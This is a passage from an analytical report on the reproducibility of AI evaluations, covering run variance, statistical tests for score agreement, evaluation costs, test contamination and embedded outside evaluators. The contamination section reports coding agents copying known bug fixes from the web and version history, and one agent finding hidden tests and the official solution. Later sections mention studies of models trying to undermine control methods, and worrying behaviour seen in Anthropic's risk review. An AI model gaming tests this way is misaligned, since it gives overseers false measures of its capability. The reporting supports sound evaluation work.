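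*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities shift when the same prompts are run alongside different sets of other prompts. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted most, and those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. The pattern was similar across all four models tested and on both Nvidia and Huawei GPUs. A seed is therefore least reliable where more than one token has a substantial chance of being picked.

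Setting a seed makes sampling repeatable when the model's probabilities are the same in every run. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the same prompt and seed give the same answer at any temperature, and different seeds give different answers. Evaluators of open-weight models could therefore publish ten seeds with their ten scores, for example, and a checker with the same set-up could reproduce each score exactly. A single seed would be much less informative, because an exact match would not show whether the published score was unusually high by chance.

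### Small differences in long agent runs

Agents turn small differences in wording into different actions. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two greedy runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a task that required adding a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

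To measure the effect on scores, they tested 12 set-ups, combining three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperatures. They ran each one ten times on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between each set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two runs picked at random would usually be closer than that, since the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. But most published scores come from a single run, so readers can't tell whether it was one of the better ones.

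Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the first difference between runs but did not make the scores steadier. For DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. The standard deviation of the scores was not lower at temperature 0 for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of it.

The set of problems an agent solves can change much more between runs than its score. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of an agent based on GPT-4 scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. The agent solved 32.7% of the problems at least once across the six runs, so a typical run missed nearly half of those problems.

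### When the computer changes the score

Other differences between runs do not average out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computers the agent worked on.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this as a strict limit and stopped any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers go over temporarily. To find out how much this difference mattered, Anthropic tested the same Claude model with the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

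| Limit on resources | Tasks that failed because of the infrastructure | Change in score from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Memory beyond that made some tasks easier. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out before the agent has written any of its solution. An agent that implements the mathematics from scratch can pass with either amount of memory.

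The 6-point gap is between the two extremes, and most evaluators would choose something in between. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. But a difference in resources affects every run, so averaging more runs won't remove it. Checkers need to know the resource limits and use the same ones. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method when they set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

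Anthropic's staff have also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the API responds more slowly when it is busy. They haven't measured this formally. They suggest running an evaluation at different times of day and on several days.

### A test for whether two scores agree

If exact agreement isn't possible, a checker needs to know how far apart two scores can be before the gap is suspicious. That limit depends on how many tasks the model passes in some runs and fails in others.

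Let *p_i* be the probability that the model passes task *i* in any one run. The result for that task is either 1 or 0, and its variance is *p_i*(1 − *p_i*). This is zero for a task that the model always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chance is one half. The score is the average over *n* tasks. If the results of different tasks are independent, then:

*variance of the score between runs = mean of p_i(1 − p_i) ÷ n*

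The square root of this variance is the re-run standard error, the typical distance between one run's score and the average over many runs.

Consider again the evaluation with 500 tasks and a published score of 60.0%. Suppose the model's chances are as follows:

| Number of tasks | Chance of passing each | Variance for each | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
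| 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 |

The expected score is 300 out of 500, or 60%. Only the last 200 tasks contribute variance, so the mean variance is 200 × 0.25 ÷ 500 = 0.10. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0002, and the square root is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

Both the published run and the checker's run vary, so the variance of their difference is twice that of a single run, which makes its standard error 2.0 points. Two runs of the same evaluation will differ by no more than about 3.9 points (1.96 × 2.0) 95% of the time. If the checker gets 57%, the result is consistent with the published 60%, but at 55%, something other than chance probably caused the difference.

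The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured fit this formula. With 500 tasks, the re-run standard error can't exceed 2.2 points, which it would reach only if the model had an even chance on every task. The standard deviations for all 12 of their set-ups were below that limit.

Nobody knows the values of *p_i*, and one run isn't enough to find them, because a task that passed once might pass always or only half the time. But a checker who has the log can compare the two runs task by task. If nothing has changed, a task is just as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. In the example, about 100 of the 500 tasks will switch, and close to 50 should go each way. A split of 45 and 55, which moves the score by 2 points, would happen fairly often by chance. A split of 40 and 60, which moves it by 4 points, is borderline, because chance produces a split at least that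 uneven only about 6% of the time. A split of 35 and 65 would be rare. This comparison is called McNemar's test. It requires the result for each task, which is another reason to publish logs as well as scores.

Even without a log, the largest possible variance is sometimes enough to show that two results differ by more than chance. Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. With 198 questions, the re-run standard error is at most 3.6 points for one run and 0.9 for an average of 16. Even if Anthropic's figure came from a single run, chance would produce a gap above 7.2 points less than 5% of the time. The gap was 10 points, so Epoch AI was right to look for a difference in the settings.

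### How many runs a checker needs

A result inside the 3.9-point limit is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the model's true score had fallen by 3 points, a comparison of two single runs would usually miss it.

Averaging more runs makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so eight runs reduce it from 1.4 points to 0.5, but they cost eight times as much as one. Two averages of eight runs each should differ by no more than about 1.4 points 95% of the time.

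Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a true difference of *Δ* points when the standard deviation between runs is *σ* points. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is:

*runs on each side ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ Δ)²*

| True difference | Lowest σ in their study (0.7) | Median σ (1.5) | Highest σ (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
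| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

In the worked example, *σ* is 1.4, so eight runs on each side are just enough to detect a difference of 2 points. If the original evaluator published only one run, the checker can't reach this precision however many runs they do, because the error in the original score remains.

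A checker who wants to confirm a score, and not merely fail to refute it, should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Suppose the two sides agree that a difference under 2 points is unimportant. Each side averages eight runs, and the averages differ by 0.5 points. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.9 to 1.9 points, entirely within the 2-point margin, so the checker can report that the scores agree. With one run each and the same difference, the interval would run from −3.4 to 4.4 points, which is too wide to support that conclusion.

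These calculations assume that tasks vary independently. A server fault that spoils 50 tasks at once, or a memory limit that differs between the two runs, can make the scores differ by more than the formula predicts. A large gap is therefore a reason to compare the logs and machines before attributing it to the model or the evaluator.

### The same tasks or new ones

The re-run standard error applies to the same 500 tasks. Many readers want to know how well the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. This adds a second source of error, because a different 500 tasks might have been easier or harder. If the evaluator drew the tasks at random from a large pool, the standard error of a single run's score as an estimate of performance on the whole pool is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500, or 2.2 points.

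A checker who used the 2.2-point error to compare two runs on the same tasks would allow a gap of up to 6.1 points and could miss a real change. An evaluator who reported the 1.4-point error as the uncertainty about the model's general ability would overstate the result's precision.

Extra runs reduce the error for new tasks much less than the re-run error, because they don't change which tasks are in the test. Eight runs cut the re-run error from 1.4 to 0.5 points, but the new-task error only from 2.2 to 1.7. Running 1,000 tasks once would cut the new-task error to 1.5 points with a quarter as many attempts.

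## What a re-run costs

Anyone who builds Gentleman's leukemia compendium uses measurements that Golub and colleagues collected in the 1990s. The laboratory work was expensive but only had to be done once. Repeating the analysis takes a little computer time, as does re-rendering an evaluation from its log. Re-querying the model costs far more because its answers are the data, and a checker has to buy a new set every time. Premise 4 of the argument for transfer is that someone other than the original evaluator can afford to re-query.

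### The price of one evaluation

Model owners charge by the token, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. In September 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, while Google charged $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task. If an agent reads 300,000 tokens and writes 10,000, the attempt costs $5.25 with Opus 4.1 and about 3 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, before any discount for repeated text.

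*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (EvalEval Coalition, 2026) lists the prices of whole evaluations. The HAL team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or $1.84 each on average. One run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, cost as much as $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per run. Most of that is for the agent's model calls, but $1,320 covers a second model that grades the work. With OpenAI's o1 as the grader, grading alone would cost about $16,600, so even re-scoring can be expensive.

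Those prices are at the high end. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives both the median and the maximum price for seven of HAL's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one run | Highest cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
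| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

At the median prices, a checker could run one agent on all seven tests for about $790, which many research groups could afford. But some of these tests are cheap because they are small. With 50 tasks, the re-run standard error can be as high as 7 percentage points, so a single run may be weak evidence of whether a published score is right. The earlier 500-task example needed eight runs to detect a 2-point difference, and eight runs of everything on HAL would cost about $320,000.

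The EvalEval article also cites Ndzomga's $46,000 total as an "independent reproduction" of HAL's bill. But Ndzomga added up the costs that HAL recorded for its own runs, including some newer ones. That is a re-render, because nobody paid to run the agents again.

Newer models are not necessarily cheaper to test. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an average cost per task of $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.21 for GPT-5.6 Luna on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. Sol scored one point lower than Fable 5. The tasks differ from HAL's, so the comparison is rough. Someone checking a disputed score has to re-run the model that produced it, even if another model is cheaper.

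### Who can pay

A developer testing its own model pays the cost of running it, while outsiders normally pay the list price. The EvalEval article says that money now limits academics, journalists and even government AI safety institutes before technical ability does. By its figures, comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000.

Even specialist organizations do fewer runs to save money. When Epoch AI compared the companies that host open-weight models, it averaged four runs per model instead of the usual 8 to 32 "for cost reasons". OpenRouter donated the credits for many of these tests.

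Developers also subsidize the people who check their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used a stolen key for three weeks before METR disclosed the incident. The model's developer had supplied the credits free, so METR did not lose $600,000 in cash.

Free credits allow checks that nobody would otherwise pay for. They also let the developer decide who gets to check its scores and how often, and a journalist who suspects that a score is inflated may not be given any. A developer could reduce this problem by promising a fixed amount of credit to any qualified group that wants to repeat a published safety test, regardless of what the group expects to find.

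### Fewer tasks and shorter runs

Evaluators have greatly shrunk tests that consist of single questions. Stanford's HELM tests cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. Later researchers got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Others cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated a model's score with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, so a few can stand in for the rest.

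Agent tests have less to cut, since most start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks. Ndzomga's method keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. In a standard model of test questions, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of passing. This is also the variance of the task's result between runs. A task that agents pass 95% of the time therefore gives about a fifth as much information as one they pass half the time. Dropping the very easy and very hard tasks removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which makes a run roughly 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. On tests where agents operate a computer, *cua-speedrun* (2026) preserved the ranking with 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, nearly a sixfold cut, but needed 52 of the 63 in OSWorld2.

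A small set that ranks agents correctly may still be no use for checking a score. Ndzomga found that rankings held up well when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, but the small sets predicted only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90%, even with the best selection method for each benchmark. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability. A reported score of 60% is such a claim. A smaller set is also noisier. Cutting SWE-bench Verified Mini from 50 tasks to 21 saves about $95 at the median price but raises the largest possible re-run standard error from 7 points to 11.

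Another way to save is to shorten each attempt. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting the outcome of an agent's run before it finishes, which replaces part of the measurement with a forecast. Capping the number of tokens is simpler, but it can change the result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in one of its hacking suites were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

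At Opus 4.1's input price, 30 million tokens would cost $450 for one attempt, again before discounts. A checker who set a lower cap to save money could get a much lower score and wrongly accuse the evaluator of inflating the original score. The log should include the cap with the other settings, and a re-query has to use the same cap.

### Paying once and sharing the log

The EvalEval article describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for much the same evaluation. If the first of them published the full log in a shared format, the others could start from it and spend their money on something new.

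Ndzomga's study needed results for hundreds of agents on individual tasks, which Ndzomga took from HAL and Terminal-Bench instead of paying for new runs. The study would have been impossible with only overall scores, which are all that most benchmarks publish. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one plain table with a row for every attempt, because even public results are often scattered across files that take a lot of work to combine.

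According to the EvalEval article, using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. The article gives no calculation, and the claim looks doubtful for agents, since halving the number of runs saves about as much as Ndzomga's filter. But reuse keeps every task and the actual scores.

A shared log can't show whether the model would give similar answers again. If the evaluator unknowingly used a reseller's substitute model, everyone who reuses the log inherits the mistake. Sharing works best when some of the money it saves goes to re-querying the model. For example, a group with $1,000 could take the first run from the log and spend the money on a second.

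### Checking a random sample

A checker could draw records at random from an evaluation log and check each one thoroughly. Similarly, financial auditors usually examine only some invoices, and survey companies call back only some of the people their interviewers claim to have spoken to.

Suppose 5% of the records are wrong. Each record drawn has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 60 in a sample are correct is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

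*chance of finding at least one wrong record = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.046 = 0.954*

If the checker examines 60 records and finds no errors, it is unlikely that 5% or more of the log is wrong. Detecting rarer errors requires a larger sample.

| Share of records that are wrong | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The sample hardly needs to grow with the log. Sixty records are enough for a log of 500 attempts or for HAL's 21,730. At HAL's average price, repeating 60 attempts would cost about $110, compared with $40,000 for all of them. The checker should draw the sample after the evaluator has published the log, so that nobody can edit the chosen records beforehand.

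The calculation assumes that the checker can recognize a wrong record by reading it, which is often true of grading. Liu found that TAU-bench's grader had run in only 51% of one scaffold's conversations. Someone who opened five of those conversations at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one without a real grade, and would not have needed to call a model.

Re-querying gives a much less clear answer, because a different result doesn't prove that the record is wrong. In the earlier example, about 100 of the 500 tasks switch between pass and fail from one run to the next, so a sample of 60 would contain about 12 switches even if every record were correct. If the evaluator had falsely recorded passes for 25 tasks that the model always fails, which is 5% of the log, the sample would contain about 15 switches. A correct log would produce 15 or more about one time in five.

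Repeating each sampled task several times helps only somewhat, because a correct record can still look wrong. A model that passes a task 90% of the time will fail it in one published run out of ten, and has a 43% chance of passing eight repeats in a row. About 4% of correct records for such tasks would therefore show a failure that the repeats seem to contradict, nearly as many as the 5% the checker is looking for.

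Sixty tasks are also too few to check the overall score. In the same example, chance alone could make the sample's average differ from the published results for those tasks by up to 11 points. Ndzomga also found that some random sets of tasks ranked agents well and others badly, although *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites evidence that random sampling is hard to improve on for previously untested systems.

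The audit is therefore most useful for finding errors visible in the stored record, such as bad grades, missing tools and failed requests. It also works for re-querying if the evaluator ran an open-weight model in a properly tested deterministic mode, because any difference on the same set-up is then a reason to investigate.

### Waiting for prices to fall

These figures may soon look small, because the price of reaching a given benchmark score is falling quickly. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimated that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) later estimated an average of 13-fold a year. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score to less than 5-fold a year two years later.

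By one estimate, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of running all 198 questions fell from about $59 to about 8 cents.

GPT-5.6 Luna's low price makes it cheaper to find out whether AI can answer graduate-level science questions, but not to check o3's score. That requires querying o3 itself, at whatever price OpenAI charges, and is possible only until OpenAI withdraws the model. HAL's results include Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired in August 2026, ten months after the HAL paper appeared. If prices fell 13-fold a year, an equally capable model would by then have cost about an eighth as much, but nobody could use it to check whether HAL had measured Opus 4.1 correctly. Even the top-ranked model may be unavailable. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence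 Index while Artificial Analysis listed it as unavailable.

Cottier concludes that falling prices make early evaluation more urgent. Thorough testing of the newest capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year, and soon afterwards those capabilities become cheap enough for many more people to use. If a safety test missed something dangerous, a check delayed until prices fell would come after the danger had spread.

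Waiting for a re-run to get cheaper is more reasonable for open-weight models, because a checker can keep the weights and rent the hardware later. But the savings will probably come more slowly. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score has fallen much faster than the price of computing, and a checker who must run the original weights can't switch to a smaller model that gets the same score.

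## Tests and records that cannot be published

Some evaluators could publish every task and answer but have good reasons not to. Later models may train on the tasks and score higher without being any more capable. Some safety tests also contain information that could help someone attack a computer system or make a weapon. Premise 5 of the argument for transfer is that publishing the materials does no harm and doesn't spoil the test. These risks make it false for many of the evaluations that outsiders most want to check.

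### How publishing a test raises later scores

Evaluators call a test contaminated when the model could get at the answers before or during it. The slower route runs through training:

1. An evaluator publishes 500 tasks with their answers, or a log that contains them.
2. Other people copy the tasks to websites and code repositories.
3. A developer collects text from the web to train its next model, and the copies come with it.
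4. The model memorizes some of the answers.
5. Someone runs the test on the new model, which passes tasks it couldn't have solved unaided.

Suppose the new model would pass 60% of unseen tasks of this kind, the same as the old one, but has memorized the answers to 150 of the 500. It passes all 150, plus 60% of the other 350, which is 210. Its score is 360 out of 500, or 72%. Re-rendering and re-scoring would both reproduce the 72%, because the answers in the log are correct.

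One remedy is to keep some tasks private, as *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends. The paper is from ISED, the Canadian government department that hosts the country's AI safety institute. If the evaluator had picked 100 comparable tasks at random and never released them, the model would score about 60% on those and 72% on the public ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. A 5-point gap would be weak evidence of contamination, so a private set this small detects only heavy contamination.

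Keeping some tasks private doesn't fully protect a test either. Developers can use the released tasks to generate similar ones for training, so ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. They also have to send the private tasks to the model. If the model is closed, its owner receives a copy every time, and the tasks stay private only if the owner doesn't train on them.

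### Agents that look up the answer

An agent with web access can look up a benchmark's answers even if it hasn't memorized them. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers fixed long ago, so the fixes are on the public web and sometimes also in the version history of the code that the agent receives. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measures how often agents find these fixes. It comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and a coding model called Composer.

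A second model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, set to maximum effort, to fix bugs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The reviewing model was not shown which attempts had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Usually it found the corrected code on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9% of the attempts, the agent searched the version history for the future change that fixed the bug. One agent came across a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the official solution.

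Jain then repeated the tests in a sealed set-up, which removed the history and blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Normal set-up | Sealed set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

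On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the normal set-up but by only 6 in the sealed one. More than half of the apparent progress therefore disappeared when the agents couldn't look things up. Among 18 combinations of model and effort level, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the normal set-up and last in the sealed one.

A model can look up an answer without needing it. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those successes accounted for about 55 points of its score, but sealing the test lowered the score by only 14. The model must have solved most of those bugs by itself in the sealed test. Sealing also cuts off legitimate help such as online documentation, so even the 14 points may not all be due to copied fixes. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt, because agents tried to find the fix more often when Jain told them to keep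 working without stopping.

Cursor has a commercial interest here, since it promotes its own benchmark built from private code. But its own model had the largest fall in the study, which makes the result more believable.

### Why clinical data don't have this problem

The next AI model may have been trained on a published test, which could inflate its score. Clinical datasets don't carry this risk, because publishing them doesn't change the patients. Golub and colleagues' leukemia measurements are the same now as in 1999, however many statisticians have downloaded them. Statisticians can still mislead themselves by trying methods on a famous dataset until one happens to fit, but they can check the result on new patients, whom the publication hasn't affected.

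Contamination mostly harms future uses of a test, not checks of a past result. If a model finished training before the evaluator published the tasks, publication doesn't make its score any less valid, and anyone can re-score the stored answers. A checker can also safely re-query the model if the model has no web access. With web access, the model could find the published log and score higher than it did the first time, so the checker should block the pages that contain the log.

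An evaluator could keep a test private while it is in use and publish everything when a new version replaces it. But the developer may have retired the model by then, and outsiders could then only re-score the stored answers.

### Tests that could help someone do harm

Some tests are unsafe to publish even after a delay. Developers and governments test whether models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and these tests can include detailed questions with correct answers. The log from testing a capable model may contain more useful answers. Logs from tests of a model's safeguards are also risky to publish because they record which prompts got past the safeguards. According to ISED, publishing all of this material would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook" for the tested models.

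ISED's general rule is to withhold only what is dangerous or would spoil the test. ISED distinguishes three audiences, each of which could check a different part of the result.

| Audience | What ISED suggests sharing | What the audience could check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | How the evaluators made and validated the tasks, general descriptions, possibly invented examples | The arithmetic, if the evaluator also publishes a score for each task |
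| Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organizations | More sensitive material, under controls | The grades, if they receive the tasks and answers |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including weaknesses in the model | Everything, though it has a stake in the outcome |

An executable report can still be useful to the public. The evaluator could replace each hazardous question with a number and publish 500 rows that record whether the model passed, failed or never answered. Readers could rebuild the score, compute its uncertainty and see how it changes if unanswered questions count as wrong. But they couldn't discover that the grader had rejected eight correct answers because the letters were in bold. The evaluator also has to consider what the rows reveal, because a column that names the method behind each successful attack on the safeguards could be nearly as useful to an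 attacker as the prompts.

An evaluator who has run a careless test has a motive to call the tasks too dangerous to share. The public can't tell this excuse from real caution, so someone independent has to see the withheld material.

### How statisticians check results from confidential data

Economists and medical researchers have long worked with data they can't publish. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) explains that tax, income and health records about individuals are often open only to approved researchers inside a secure computing environment. Other researchers can read the resulting article, and perhaps the code, but they can't run the code on the data without getting approval themselves.

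In France, many of these records are held at the Secure Data Access Centre (CASD). Gadouche (2019), its director, describes a system that strictly verifies each user's identity and keeps the files confined. CASD works with cascad, a nonprofit agency that re-runs researchers' code and certifies the results. According to CASD, French public research bodies and universities fund cascad. A certification goes roughly like this:

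1. The researcher sends cascad the draft article, the code and a file that explains how to use them, as cascad requires.
2. The authority responsible for the data gives permission, which usually means France's statistical confidentiality committee.
3. A cascad reviewer runs the code on the confidential data, in a secure environment separate from the one the researcher used.
4. The reviewer compares the output with the tables and figures in the article.
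5. If they match, cascad issues a certificate, which the researcher can send to a journal with the manuscript, according to Times Higher Education's *Data police force will help clean up research*.

This is still a small operation. CASD reports a little over 30 certifications of work on its data since the pilot.

*Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) describes how Portugal's central bank does the checking itself. Researchers receive altered data that look like the real records but give meaningless results. They write and test their code on these data, then ask the bank's staff to run it on the originals, so they never need to see the real records.

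Code can usually be published even when the data must stay secret. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *Reproducibility when data are confidential* tells economists to publish all their code, including the parts that only run inside a secure center. Its model package has two folders. The scripts in the first prepare and analyze the confidential data and create a smaller dataset that is safe to release. The scripts in the second use public data to make the tables, figures and numbers quoted in the text.

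An evaluator of a hazardous capability could copy this arrangement almost exactly. The harness and grader would run in private and write out a table of scores by task. A public Quarto report, which anyone could build, would do the remaining analysis from that table.

### What a certificate would say about an evaluation

A cascad certificate confirms only that a paper's code, run on its data, produces the numbers in its tables and figures. It doesn't confirm that the data are accurate or that the method suits the question. For example, a reviewer who had only run the Duke cancer team's code would have certified the wrong numbers.

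For an AI evaluation, the equivalent claim would be that the published grader and report code give 60.0% when run on a stored log that the certifier has seen. To check this, the certifier would re-score the log and re-render the report, and the numbers should match exactly when the grader is a program. The certifier could also audit a random sample of 60 records. The evaluator could publish the log's checksum beside the certificate so that a later auditor could confirm they had received the same file.

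A re-query would need a looser certificate, which could say only that the second run came within a margin agreed beforehand.

The arrangement in Portugal could be adapted to test closed models. An outside researcher without access to a closed model's weights could write a harness, try it on an open-weight model and ask the developer's staff to run it on the closed one. But the developer's staff would be testing their own product, whereas the central bank's staff have little reason to care how a regression about someone else's firms turns out.

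The same conflict affects any certificate for a closed model. French economists don't own the tax records they analyze, and the committee that gives cascad access to those records has no stake in the economists' conclusions. With a closed model, the company whose score is in doubt often owns the model, the log and the computers, and decides who gets access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic's reason is similar to the one for secure data centers. It can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows the material to an evaluator who publishes conclusions.

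Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it has the final say on what falls into them. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models among the exclusions. METR is allowed to say publicly how much access it actually got.

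A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with separate jobs: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

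Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is the most relevant to checking evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, including transcripts of earlier runs and the models' raw reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

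In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Government institutes have tested OpenAI's models too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK institutes and had reported outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model, so readers got the findings through OpenAI.

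| Arrangement | What the outsiders work with | What they may publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (October 2026 terms) | Internal tools and records, with a few exclusions | Findings, without approval | Details in predefined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus their own tests | Two reports | Confidential evidence and unconfirmed remarks by employees |
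| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | One report | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| US and UK institutes at OpenAI (2025) | Models before release | Findings appeared in OpenAI's system cards | Whatever OpenAI left out of its system cards |

### What embedded evaluators have found and what they had to leave out

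These reviews can catch the kind of mistake that an executable report would make visible. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Some of the evidence came from a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". If the report had computed its survey totals from the responses, any reader could have found the mistake in the line of code that handled missing answers.

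METR also thought that the survey was weak evidence and that the report didn't support its conclusion. But it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A cascad-style certification would have ended at the mismatch and couldn't have taken that other evidence into account.

Seeing the private material can change a reviewer's mind. In October, METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report under older terms that gave the company a veto, which it didn't use. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk was low. But the unpublished examples of worrying behavior convinced it that some routes to harm were more likely than the public version implied, and that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker. A member of the public would not have discovered this even by checking every published number.

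METR has also published disagreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

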